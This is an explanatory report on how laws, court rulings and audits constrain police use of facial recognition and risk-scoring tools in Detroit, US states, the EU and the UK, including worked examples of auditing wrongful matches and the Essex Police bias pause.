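In 2018 someone stole from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran a still from the security video through a face search, which returned Robert Williams as a match. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, officers then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee who had not been there during the theft, and he picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. The ACLU, quoted in Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face match.

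In his lawsuit, Williams claimed that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. He also claimed that the city had no facial recognition policy when police ran the search and had not trained officers in the risks, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

Detroit's police commissioners, a civilian oversight board, approved a first policy on facial recognition in 2019, which said that a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. The police told Michigan Public, for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that they also required three independent sign-offs after the Williams case. Officers still wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. They had a line-up as well as a match, so they could say that the match was not their sole basis.

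The 2024 settlement with Williams closes that gap. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the new police directives, which set these main rules:

- Officers can request a search only for a violent crime or a serious home invasion, and only with a still image.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead before the investigator receives it.
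- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime.
- A match and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Two commanding officers must approve either step in writing.
- The report on the search must accompany any warrant request, and prosecutors must receive it if they charge anyone.

The search report must describe any flaws in the probe image and any changes police made to it, and state how many other photographs of the candidate the database holds. If the database has five pictures of a man and the search returned only one, he may resemble the person in the probe image only in that picture.

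Police can now show a line-up only to someone who saw the culprit in person, which would have excluded the employee who picked Williams. They also can't use the photograph that the search returned. That helps little, because another photograph of a lookalike will still look like the culprit. The directive tells officers to avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, so an innocent lookalike may stand out. The protection comes mainly from the evidence police must have before the line-up.

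The directive does not specify how strong this evidence must be. A supervisor might accept the candidate's home address near the scene as sufficient, although thousands of other people live there too.

### What has happened in Detroit since

Detroit's new rules have unusually strong enforcement behind them. Breaking the facial-recognition directive is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the settlement and the city can't weaken the protections. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) adds that all officers must be trained on the new policies. Investigators who use face searches need more detailed training, which covers the higher error rates for people of colour.

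Facial-recognition searches by Detroit police have fallen sharply. BridgeDetroit reports 115 requests in 2020, 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The police describe the 2025 figure as a 91 percent drop from 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Both the police and the ACLU credit the stricter rules, but these took effect only in August 2024, and the annual totals don't show when the fall began.

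Fewer searches give police fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but the figures can't show whether the corroboration rule works when police get a match. If Detroit ran about 100 searches a year from 2017 to 2023, three of roughly 700 searches led to wrongful arrests that ended in lawsuits. At that rate, nine searches a year would produce one such arrest about every 26 years, even without new rules. The department also says it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, and nobody has measured whether more violent crimes now go unsolved.

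The settlement also required the police to review arrests and warrants that followed a face search between February 2017 and August 2023. If police had relied only on a match, or on a match and a line-up, they had to notify the prosecutor. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the review was complete but could not immediately supply its findings. The public therefore doesn't know how many people the review identified or whether prosecutors have reopened any cases. The police commissioners should ask for this information, since someone convicted on weak evidence may still be in prison.

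### State laws in the United States

BridgeDetroit counts at least 15 states that restrict or regulate police facial recognition. Some of these laws are narrow and cover only drones or body cameras. The table shows the main limits in seven of the broader ones:

| State | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Maryland | Listed crimes only; no live identification; a match needs independently obtained evidence to support probable cause |
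| Washington | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause; live identification and ongoing surveillance generally require a warrant |
| Alabama | A match alone can't establish probable cause or justify an arrest |
| Virginia | Software must meet an accuracy standard; police can't use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant |
| Maine | Serious crimes only, with probable cause that the unknown person committed one; a match alone is not probable cause |
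| Massachusetts | A court order for most searches, which state or federal agencies carry out |
| Montana | A warrant for most searches; no continuous facial surveillance |

Maryland's facial-recognition law, which took effect in October 2024, limits the crimes for which police can run a search. Prosecutors can use a match to support probable cause when they apply for a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but generally not as evidence at trial. The statute has no general requirement that police get a warrant before a search, although BridgeDetroit says it does. Its wording also leaves room to argue that a line-up counts as independent evidence, an argument that Detroit's rule excludes.

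Warrant laws and corroboration laws address different mistakes. In Montana, a judge considers the search before anyone knows whose face it will return, which can stop police from searching for people without good reason. But a search with a valid warrant can still return the wrong person. A corroboration rule protects that person better, though it does less for people whose photographs police search unnecessarily.

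Courts enforce most of these laws when a defendant challenges an arrest or the evidence, so the laws are of little use to people who never learn about the search. Maryland's duty to disclose searches to defendants is therefore as important as its limits on what a match can prove.

There is good evidence that a written rule isn't enough to stop arrests without corroboration. Most of the 15 departments that The Washington Post found making such arrests had rules against them. Unlike those rules, Detroit's directive requires specific people to sign their names before an arrest, and a court can punish the city for ignoring it.

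### Human review under the EU's AI Act

Other rules require human review, so that someone with the authority to reject an output examines it properly. The European Union's AI Act requires this for "high-risk" systems, including most of those that police use to identify people or assess their risk of offending. The Act does not apply in Britain or the United States.

Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the organisation using the system must then assign this oversight to people with the necessary skills. While lawmakers were drafting the Act, the European Parliament warned that a human check is not always a workable correction, but the final text does not repeat this warning.

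Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which covers live facial recognition and searches of stored images. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The experiments on second reviewers suggest that it is important for these checks to be separate.

But the article lets police, migration and border authorities skip the second person if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government could therefore exempt its police from the rule even where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

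Article 26(10) covers searches after the event. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and can be reviewed by a court. They can apply up to 48 hours after starting. They do not need authorisation for a first attempt to identify a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence.

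If the phone shop in the invented burglary had been in Lyon instead of Leeds, Hale could have searched for the unknown burglar without authorisation, because he was trying to make an initial identification. Police would have needed authorisation to then trace Daniel Marsh through months of stored footage from the city's cameras.

The same article forbids police from making a decision that legally harms someone, such as an arrest, based solely on the output of such a search. The word "solely" is difficult to apply because an officer who glances at two photographs and agrees with the software could claim that the decision rested partly on human judgement. Thames Valley Police made that claim after arresting Alvi Choudhury.

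Police do not have to follow most of these rules yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them:

| Provision | Applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on most live identification by police (Article 5) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling (Article 5) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Confirmation by two people (Article 14(5)) | From 2 December 2027 |
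| Limits on searches after the event (Article 26(10)) | From 2 December 2027 |

Some police forces will have longer to comply, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use, unless the design changes significantly before then. Data protection authorities will supervise most police systems, but it is not yet clear how strictly.

### Two EU court rulings on human review

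In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a human check must involve. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the rules on passenger name records, the data airlines collect with each booking. Governments automatically compare these records with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out people involved in terrorism or serious crime.

The court upheld the system but interpreted its rules strictly. Staff must review every match individually before passing it to the authorities that might act on it. They need objective criteria for deciding whether the person may really be involved in serious crime, and must record how they decided. If they disagree with the automated result, their conclusion takes priority. The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement.

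According to the judgment, human review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people picked out by the automated comparison had been wrongly matched. Human review can therefore remove many errors, at least when reviewers have passport numbers and dates of birth to check. The figures don't show how many errors the reviewers missed, and someone comparing two similar faces has less information to check.

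In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court considered a human decision that closely follows a score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

The court disagreed. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating the score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the restrictions because the lender makes the loan decision, and the lender might not be able to explain the score.

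This reasoning could help people whom police treat according to a risk grade, but the ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover police work against crime. A separate directive has a similar rule for police, and a court would have to decide whether the same interpretation applies. Even if it does, a country can authorise automated decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene.

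The second limit is that SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, while a police force may both calculate a score and act on it. A force that does both has less excuse for not explaining the score, so the gap that worried the court is smaller.

How strongly a decision depends on a score is a question of fact. In *SCHUFA*, the German case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. VioGén is fairly similar, because Spanish police must apply the protection measures attached to each grade. But an investigator who receives a face match and then finds the suspect's fingerprints at the scene has not drawn strongly on the match. A lawyer who wants to rely on *SCHUFA* should therefore ask the force how often officers disregard the output, and what else they knew when they followed it.

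The ruling does not bind British courts. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is instead whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". A court may have to decide whether a quick visual comparison meets that test.

### What the courts decided in Bridges

Other rules limit officers' freedom to choose whom to look for and where. They are meant to prevent arbitrary use, such as putting cameras outside a mosque on an officer's hunch. In Britain, these rules have come mainly from two court cases on live facial recognition.

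Ed Bridges believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). He lost his case against the force in the High Court in 2019 but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion, that its data protection assessment was deficient, and that it had not properly considered whether the facial-recognition software might be biased by race or sex.

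The Court of Appeal found that the policies left police too much discretion, because they were too vague about who could go on a watchlist and set no rules on where police could use the cameras. The court did not require Parliament to pass a law, and accepted that a local police policy can supply the missing rules. It also said that a policy should require the system to automatically and almost instantly delete the data of anyone who does not match.

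Bridges asked the High Court for stricter limits but did not get them. He wanted police to use the cameras only in places such as airports and large public events, and only when there was a reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that someone they were looking for would be there. He also wanted watchlists to include only serious criminals. The High Court later noted that neither court had thought the law required any of these limits.

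He also lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on a passer-by whom police don't stop to be negligible, and added that scanning many other people does not give that effect more weight. Critics of mass scanning dispute this, arguing that checking the identity of millions of people changes a public place even if each scan lasts a fraction of a second.

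### What Thompson and Carlo left undecided

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo brought the second case against the Metropolitan Police. Police had stopped Thompson after mistaking him for his brother, and Carlo is the director of Big Brother Watch. The case led the force to review its policy before the hearing, and the force accepted that parts of it were not clearly expressed. According to Big Brother Watch, the new policy of September 2024 removed some broad watchlist categories, such as associates of people already on the list. The claimants then challenged the new policy.

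The claimants argued that the force's policy on live facial recognition gave officers so much choice over where to put cameras that it did not count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights. The test is whether the use of a power depends in practice on officers' will rather than on the rules. The claimants accepted that the force has the power to use live facial recognition, and did not argue that its use was disproportionate.

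Their expert, Professor Martin Utley, calculated that the rules on crime hotspots allowed cameras in 85 percent of the force's area. A later calculation gave 62 percent. The High Court refused to admit his reports, saying that the figures covered only one part of the policy and did not show that officers could choose places on a whim.

Utley had measured how much the rule permits, but the judges were deciding whether it was clear. A rule that allows cameras anywhere in London on weekdays would be very clear but would hardly restrict the police. The claimants had not raised proportionality, which concerns how much the police should be allowed to do.

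In April 2026 the court dismissed the claim. It found that the policy's limits on purpose, watchlists and locations work together, and that an officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate. The claimants had objected to officers using "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The court took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which officers must apply to a specific question about crime rates.

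The force accepted that three watchlist categories need no link to the location: suspected serious criminals, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under joint supervision. Longer lists produce more false alerts, so adding these names increases a passer-by's risk of a wrongful stop, even if the force's strict threshold keeps that risk low. This weakens the judges' argument that adding such names to a list police can already use to find somebody causes no further intrusion on innocent people.

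The judgment leaves several questions open:

- **Necessity and proportionality.** The court did not decide whether London needs this much scanning. The force's own policy says that a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, so numbers count for more there than they did in *Bridges*.
- **Discrimination.** The judges said that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legal test, but that the claimants had barely argued the point. The law firm CMS, in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, reads this as a sign that a challenge with proper evidence may succeed.
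- **Reused watchlists.** Records from 2023 and 2024 show lists of identical size at different locations, which the court agreed was hard to explain as coincidence. It reached no conclusion because the claimants had not prepared their case on this basis.
- **Fixed cameras.** The court declined to consider permanent systems like the one in Croydon, calling this speculation.

Part of a hotspot watchlist must fit the types of crime at that location, so it matters whether a force reuses its lists. An oversight board can't compare old lists once the force has deleted them, so it should ask the force to keep a record of each list's criteria and how many names each criterion produced.

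SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that London police plan to mount fixed facial-recognition cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. In the six-month Croydon trial, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people.

Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and the legal blog Inforrm repeated this in May 2026. The campaign has not said in its published statements whether a court has given him permission to appeal. The judgment stands unless a higher court overturns it.

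Court cases can make a force write clearer rules, as both of these did, but they are a poor way to check whether officers follow those rules. Someone has to bring each case and fund it, as Big Brother Watch is trying to do through donations, and judges decide only the points the claimants raise. The UK government's planned statute could settle some of the questions the judges left open.

### Bans on live identification and crime prediction in the EU

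Lawmakers ban some uses because they think no review or corroboration can make them acceptable. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes: finding particular victims or missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes.

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing live use. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The definition of live use includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by briefly delaying the search.

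These limits are much tighter than London's. In the invented Croydon stop, police were looking for a man who had missed court on a burglary charge. Ordinary burglary is not on the EU's list, so police in Paris could not scan a crowd for him.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess someone's risk of committing a crime. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

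The word "solely" makes this ban narrow. The ban does not cover tools that estimate who may become a victim. It might not have covered the list in Pasco County either, because analysts chose the final targets by hand and the points system they used may have been too simple to count as AI. Yet deputies there harassed people more seriously than police did in any other documented scoring programme discussed here.

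Hungary was an early test of the AI Act's enforcement. In 2025 it extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned assembly, and the authorities banned that year's Budapest Pride. Rights groups argued that the extension violated the Act. Part of the dispute was whether Hungary's searches were fast enough to count as live.

### Local bans and how police got around them

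San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, restricted its police's use of it in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them. Austin officers received results from police in the neighbouring town of Leander at least 13 times. After seeing one set of photographs, an officer replied that they showed the right man, whom police later charged with aggravated assault.

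San Francisco officers made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said these requests broke the city's rules, but the department faced no consequences. He would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

The New York police department's policy generally restricts face searches to arrest and parole photographs. In 2024, a detective looking for a student protester got around this limit with help from a fire department investigator, according to the news site The City. The investigator searched for the student with Clearview AI, which uses photographs from websites, including those of people who have never been arrested.

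Police can also get around the rules by using private cameras. New Orleans lets its police request face searches for violent crimes but prohibits them from using the technology for live surveillance. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts on their phones from a privately run network of more than 200 cameras. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report appeared.

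Despite these cases, bans may still reduce police use of facial recognition. Thirteen searches in about four years is very few for a city of Austin's size, though others may have left no record. Bans also have drawbacks. The Michigan State Police argue that without facial recognition, examiners would have to analyse images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk.

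Police can ask another agency to run a search without evading the rules. Detroit has an agreement under which the Michigan State Police can run searches for its officers, and it says it includes these searches in its reports to the police commissioners. BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, who asked for $1,000 to produce the records.

A city can make its ban harder to evade by prohibiting officers from requesting or receiving search results, as well as from running searches themselves. But it can't control what agencies elsewhere do, so the agency that runs the search needs rules too. Detroit's directive requires an outside agency requesting a search to have a formal agreement with the department and give a case number. Searches for outside agencies are limited to the same serious crimes as searches by Detroit's own officers. If an agency breaks the rules, Detroit must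 stop running searches for it until it complies.

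## Testing, audits and independent oversight

Somebody outside the investigation has to be able to look up what officers did with each match to check whether they follow these rules. Many forces can count their searches or arrests, but those totals don't show how often a reviewer accepted the wrong face. To find that out, an auditor has to follow individual searches from the probe image to the end of the case.

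### What police need to record

| What to record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Every search, including those that returned nobody, with the probe image, the threshold and the officer who asked | Whether officers repeated a search until it produced a name |
| Every candidate, with rank and score | Whether reviewers simply pick whoever comes first |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons | Whether reviewers ever answer "none of these" |
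| The evidence police looked for, what they found and when | Whether corroboration came before the arrest |
| The outcome for the candidate and for the case | Whether the match was right |
| Later corrections | Whether the reviewer, and any agency that received the name, learned of the mistake |

A log for a risk tool should record the questionnaire answers, the grade, any change the officer made, and what happened to the person afterwards. Officers should write the entry when they make the decision. If they write it after an arrest has gone wrong, they may give reasons that nobody had at the time.

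Deletion rules can make errors harder to audit. The 31-day limit on keeping data from false live facial-recognition alerts protects the passer-by but also removes evidence of the mistake. A force could delete the pictures and personal details but keep an anonymous record of the score, the operator's decision and the result of the stop.

The entries also have to agree with each other. The Home Office tested live facial recognition on ferry passengers at Holyhead in Wales in November 2025 and February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, the Home Office's records show two correct alerts among 10,264 faces, but four interventions. An auditor should ask whether officers approached people without an alert or the log is wrong.

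### Calculating how many wrong matches reviewers accept

Suppose a force's software returns one candidate per search, and the log shows ten searches. The auditor fills in the last column from the outcomes:

| Search | Reviewer's decision | Evidence found before any arrest | What happened | Right person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | Fingerprint | Convicted | Yes |
| 2 | Accepted | None | Arrested, then cleared by a work record | No |
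| 3 | Rejected | – | DNA identified somebody else | No |
| 4 | Accepted | Phone location | Pleaded guilty | Yes |
| 5 | Accepted | Candidate was in prison that day | No arrest | No |
| 6 | Rejected | – | Case unsolved | Unknown |
| 7 | Accepted | Stolen goods | Convicted | Yes |
| 8 | Accepted | None | Arrested, case dropped without a reason | Unknown |
| 9 | Rejected | – | DNA later identified the candidate | Yes |
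| 10 | Accepted | None | Arrested, then another man's DNA matched | No |

Four matches are known to be wrong (searches 2, 3, 5 and 10), and the reviewer accepted three of them:

share of wrong matches accepted = wrong matches accepted ÷ all wrong matches = 3 ÷ 4 = 75 percent

The two unknown cases could change this share. It is 60 percent (three out of five) if only search 6 was also wrong, and 80 percent (four out of five) if only search 8 was. An auditor should report the range, since a force could otherwise improve its figure by closing awkward cases without a reason.

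Of the three mistakes, search 2 counts as over-reliance by the police as a whole, because they could have obtained the work record before the arrest. In search 5, an investigator caught the reviewer's mistake in time, so the police as a whole did not over-rely on the match. Whether search 10 counts depends on when the DNA result became available. If the laboratory reported it only after the arrest, and nothing else contradicted the match, the error lies with the tool and the reviewer's visual comparison. The log therefore needs to record when each piece of evidence became available.

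Auditors can rarely tell from real logs whether a reviewer was right to reject a candidate, because police seldom investigate rejected candidates. To find out, auditors can have an independent team reinvestigate a random sample of both accepted and rejected candidates.

Suppose reviewers accepted 800 candidates in a year and rejected 200. The team reinvestigates 80 of the accepted candidates and finds that four were the wrong person. It also reinvestigates 50 of the rejected candidates and finds that 45 were the wrong person. Scaled up to the whole year, reviewers accepted about 40 wrong candidates and rejected about 180, so they accepted about 18 percent of the 220 wrong candidates. Pooling the two samples would give 4 out of 49, or 8 percent, which is too low because the team checked a smaller fraction of the accepted candidates.

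Four mistakes are also too few for a precise estimate. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 35 percent. A force that wants a more precise figure has to pay for more reinvestigations or plant faces it knows are wrong.

### The data regulator's 2026 review

The ICO published the results of its audits of five police forces on 18 August 2026. Computer Weekly reported that it had promised them for spring. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. It told forces to improve senior oversight and training, and make sure staff understood their roles. It also wanted clearer records of where personal information comes from and who receives it, proper sources and time limits for images, and checks for accuracy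 and bias.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches. That is worrying because every force in England and Wales uses retrospective searches, while only some use live cameras. Leicestershire Police began testing retrospective searches in 2015. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that more than ten years later, auditors still had to recommend that the force's facial recognition policy cover its use of the national database.

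The ICO examined whether forces handled personal data properly, not whether their officers arrested the right people. A force can have good policies, trained staff and a "high" assurance rating even if no one has measured how many wrong matches its reviewers accept. In Scotland, reviewers recommended that police collect better data on how effective their retrospective searches are, according to Computer Weekly.

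Outside researchers have applied a tougher standard. MCTD's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), by a University of Cambridge team, assessed three British police deployments, including a three-month trial of phone-based facial recognition in South Wales. The audit, which had no legal effect, concluded that all three fell below minimum ethical and legal standards, partly because the deployments were so broad that they might have breached the right to privacy.

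A police force's own risk assessment is sometimes enough to keep it from using facial recognition. When Merseyside Police assessed the data protection risks of a phone app for face searches, it found about 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion. Biometric Update reports that the force has avoided using facial recognition because of these photographs.

### Essex Police's pause

Essex Police has used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. In May 2025, Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality assessment and criticised the document for relying on tests of different software. The force had said it would set its match threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally, but that figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of the NEC software used in London and South Wales, which scores matches on a different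 scale.

Essex had also commissioned two independent tests of its own system. In the first, researchers from Cambridge had 188 actors walk past the force's vans in Chelmsford, some of them on a watchlist. At the operational threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 percent of those on the list. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black people than people from other groups.

The force paused its deployments after receiving this report. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* dates the last deployment before the pause to 26 August 2025. The ICO carried out its audit that November, and the public learned of the pause only when the ICO published the results in March 2026. Accounts that date the pause to that month or attribute it to the audit therefore appear to be mistaken.

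In the second test, the laboratory's evaluation, the Corsight software did much better, recognising 89 percent of listed volunteers at the same threshold. But the laboratory used footage from deployments elsewhere, while the Cambridge team tested the force's own cameras in an Essex street. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the lower one is probably a better guide to what Essex officers can expect in similar conditions.

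The laboratory's results pointed the same way on race. The software recognised 94 percent of Black men and 86 percent of White men, though with so few volunteers the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a wanted White man is more than twice as likely to walk past undetected. That would not directly harm innocent people, but police would catch some groups more readily than others for the same offences. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, thought this warranted further investigation.

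Essex Police says in its account of the tests that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. This is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth quote its finding that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, and that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Black people made up a quarter of the sample, so if everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of at least four of the six being Black would have been about 1 in 27. Six cases are too few to settle whether the system is biased, but the force should have mentioned them.

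Before resuming, Essex consulted its supplier, the police's chief scientific adviser and a local data ethics committee. The adviser, Paul Taylor, recommended against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because officers would miss too many dangerous offenders. The committee told the force not to favour one study over the other. Essex kept the threshold at 55 and revised its procedures.

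The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) asks all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist. Essex Police says it doesn't normally collect demographic data on its watchlists because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. But those sources can be skewed, and without demographic data nobody can find out whether they are.

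Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's claim that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. At the laboratory's error rate for a watchlist of 1,800, one would expect about six. Essex may have used shorter watchlists or got better results from its cameras, but the supplier's claim still needs to be checked against the log.

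The case is still one of the better examples of police oversight in Britain. The force paid for tests that might embarrass it, and stopped using the cameras when the first result was bad. But it had scanned faces in public for months before the research began, and during the pause nobody could have made it publish the reason for stopping.

### Ethics committees and public reporting

Britain's best-known police data ethics committee advises West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner. Since 2019 it has reviewed proposed data projects and published its papers and minutes. In 2020 it considered a tool meant to predict who would commit gun or knife violence. The developers had found a coding error, and the tool's accuracy fell sharply when they corrected it. Wired reported in August 2020 that the committee had unanimously rejected the project.

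The committee was useful because it saw the tool before officers relied on it, and because its published papers let journalists report on the error. However, its advice does not bind the chief constable, and it depends on the police to bring projects forward.

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and invite comments before adopting a new one. An inspector general in the city's Department of Investigation audits compliance. In 2022 the inspector general reported that the police had largely met the law's literal requirements, but that much of the published text was generic and left out details needed for a full audit.

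The Act gives residents a policy they can hold the police to, but no record of individual searches. Residents could not have learned from the department's facial recognition policy that a detective had bypassed it with help from a fire department investigator.

Britain has no equivalent duty. In May 2026 an MP asked the government to make all forces publish consistent figures on live facial recognition and to collect those figures nationally. The policing minister pointed to planned legislation (Jones, 2026, *Police*). According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office has also promised a public-sector registry of the AI that police use, including the steps forces took to check that each tool was reliable. A defence lawyer could use such a registry to find out that a tool exists, but an auditor would still need the log to see how officers use it.

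### Who knew about the bias in the national database

On 5 December 2025 the ICO complained that it had only just learned of bias in the software that searches the Police National Database. The police had known for more than a year:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn that error rates differ between groups, and order a stricter threshold |
| October 2024 | They withdraw the order after forces complain |
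| Late November 2025 | The ICO hears of the bias for the first time |
| Early December 2025 | The public hears of it |

The Home Office says police run 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, they ran roughly 325,000 between the return to the looser threshold and the day the ICO found out. It is less clear when ministers and Home Office officials first knew, although the department is responsible for the database. The ICO said nobody had told it "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies", so both had opportunities to tell it.

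The regulator has itself made the timeline less clear. In March 2026 it wrote that the Home Office had identified the bias in December, but police chiefs had learned of it 15 months before December. It also called the bias "historic", although police were still using the software and its replacement is not due until 2027.

Data protection law requires organisations to report serious security breaches, such as a leaked database, usually within 72 hours. This requirement does not cover a test that finds unequal error rates. The police had general duties to process data fairly and to consider equality, but no equally clear deadline for telling the regulator about a bad test result. A new law could set one at little cost.

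The ICO's audits were also unlikely to uncover the problem. The ICO audited Essex Police in November 2025, the month it learned of the bias, and gave the force a high assurance rating for its retrospective searches. Auditors who visit one force can check its policies and training, but only whoever commissioned the tests knows the error rates of shared national software. The ICO could learn those rates only if it asked for the test results or someone volunteered them.

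The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity and said it would consider its next steps. In March 2026 it said the two were in "ongoing dialogue". It announced no penalty or enforcement notice in either statement.

### The government's plan of November 2026

The UK government consulted on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 13,845 submissions. It had promised a response within 12 weeks but published it on 4 November, about six months late. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026) announces a law covering facial recognition and similar technologies, with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use them.

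A single oversight body would take over the work of existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police would have to provide independent evidence that a system does not discriminate by age, sex or race. A statutory code of practice would set out the details, and a similar code would cover private companies.

The police would also need grounds to believe that wanted people may be in the area before deploying live cameras. This could change practice in London, where the Metropolitan Police's policy lets it add several categories of people to a hotspot watchlist without a link to the location. The effect would depend on the wording, because wanted people may be present on almost any busy street.

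Reports differ on how the new body could stop a deployment. Biometric Update says it could pause deployments, while IBTimes UK describes enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction. An order to pause could stop the cameras the same day, whereas police could keep scanning until a judge granted an injunction. The government's response refers only to powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards".

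The required bias tests also need a pass mark. In the laboratory's tests, the same software treated groups about equally at one threshold and unequally at another, so a certificate for the software alone would mean little. The law would have to tie approval to a specific threshold and watchlist size and to realistic images, and require a new test if police change any of them.

### What critics and experts want changed

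Big Brother Watch calls the plan "woefully weak". It objects that police would face few legal consequences for breaching a code, and that facial data would get far less protection than fingerprints or DNA. It also wants the government to stop expanding live facial recognition until the safeguards are in place.

The regulator itself, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), supports the objection to codes. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* notes that codes are not usually directly enforceable, and that oversight bodies have to act on the legislation behind them. Under the existing surveillance camera code, for example, a court can take a breach into account, but the breach alone doesn't make anyone liable. The ICO would therefore prefer detailed rules in the law itself. If the government chooses codes, the ICO wants ministers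 to write them and Parliament to approve them.

Some details could reasonably be left out of the statute. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, proposes that an act of Parliament set general rules and key safeguards, and that secondary legislation cover specific uses. Ministers can amend secondary legislation faster than an act when the technology changes, and it can still be binding. This would address much of Big Brother Watch's objection to codes without fixing every threshold in statute.

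Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that twelve campaign groups want live facial recognition limited to threats to life, serious crimes, and searches for missing people or victims of kidnapping or trafficking. They also want a judge or an independent authority to approve each deployment. According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, the government has rejected using the seriousness of the crime as the only test. It wants officers to weigh seriousness against the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights. On the same day as the government's plan, The Guardian reported that the government was considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement, including civil breaches, which would extend its use well beyond serious crime.

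William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, is more positive. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the compliance powers and the extension to other public bodies, but asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology works well enough, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He has also seen forces run live deployments differently from one another, which a national standard could correct.

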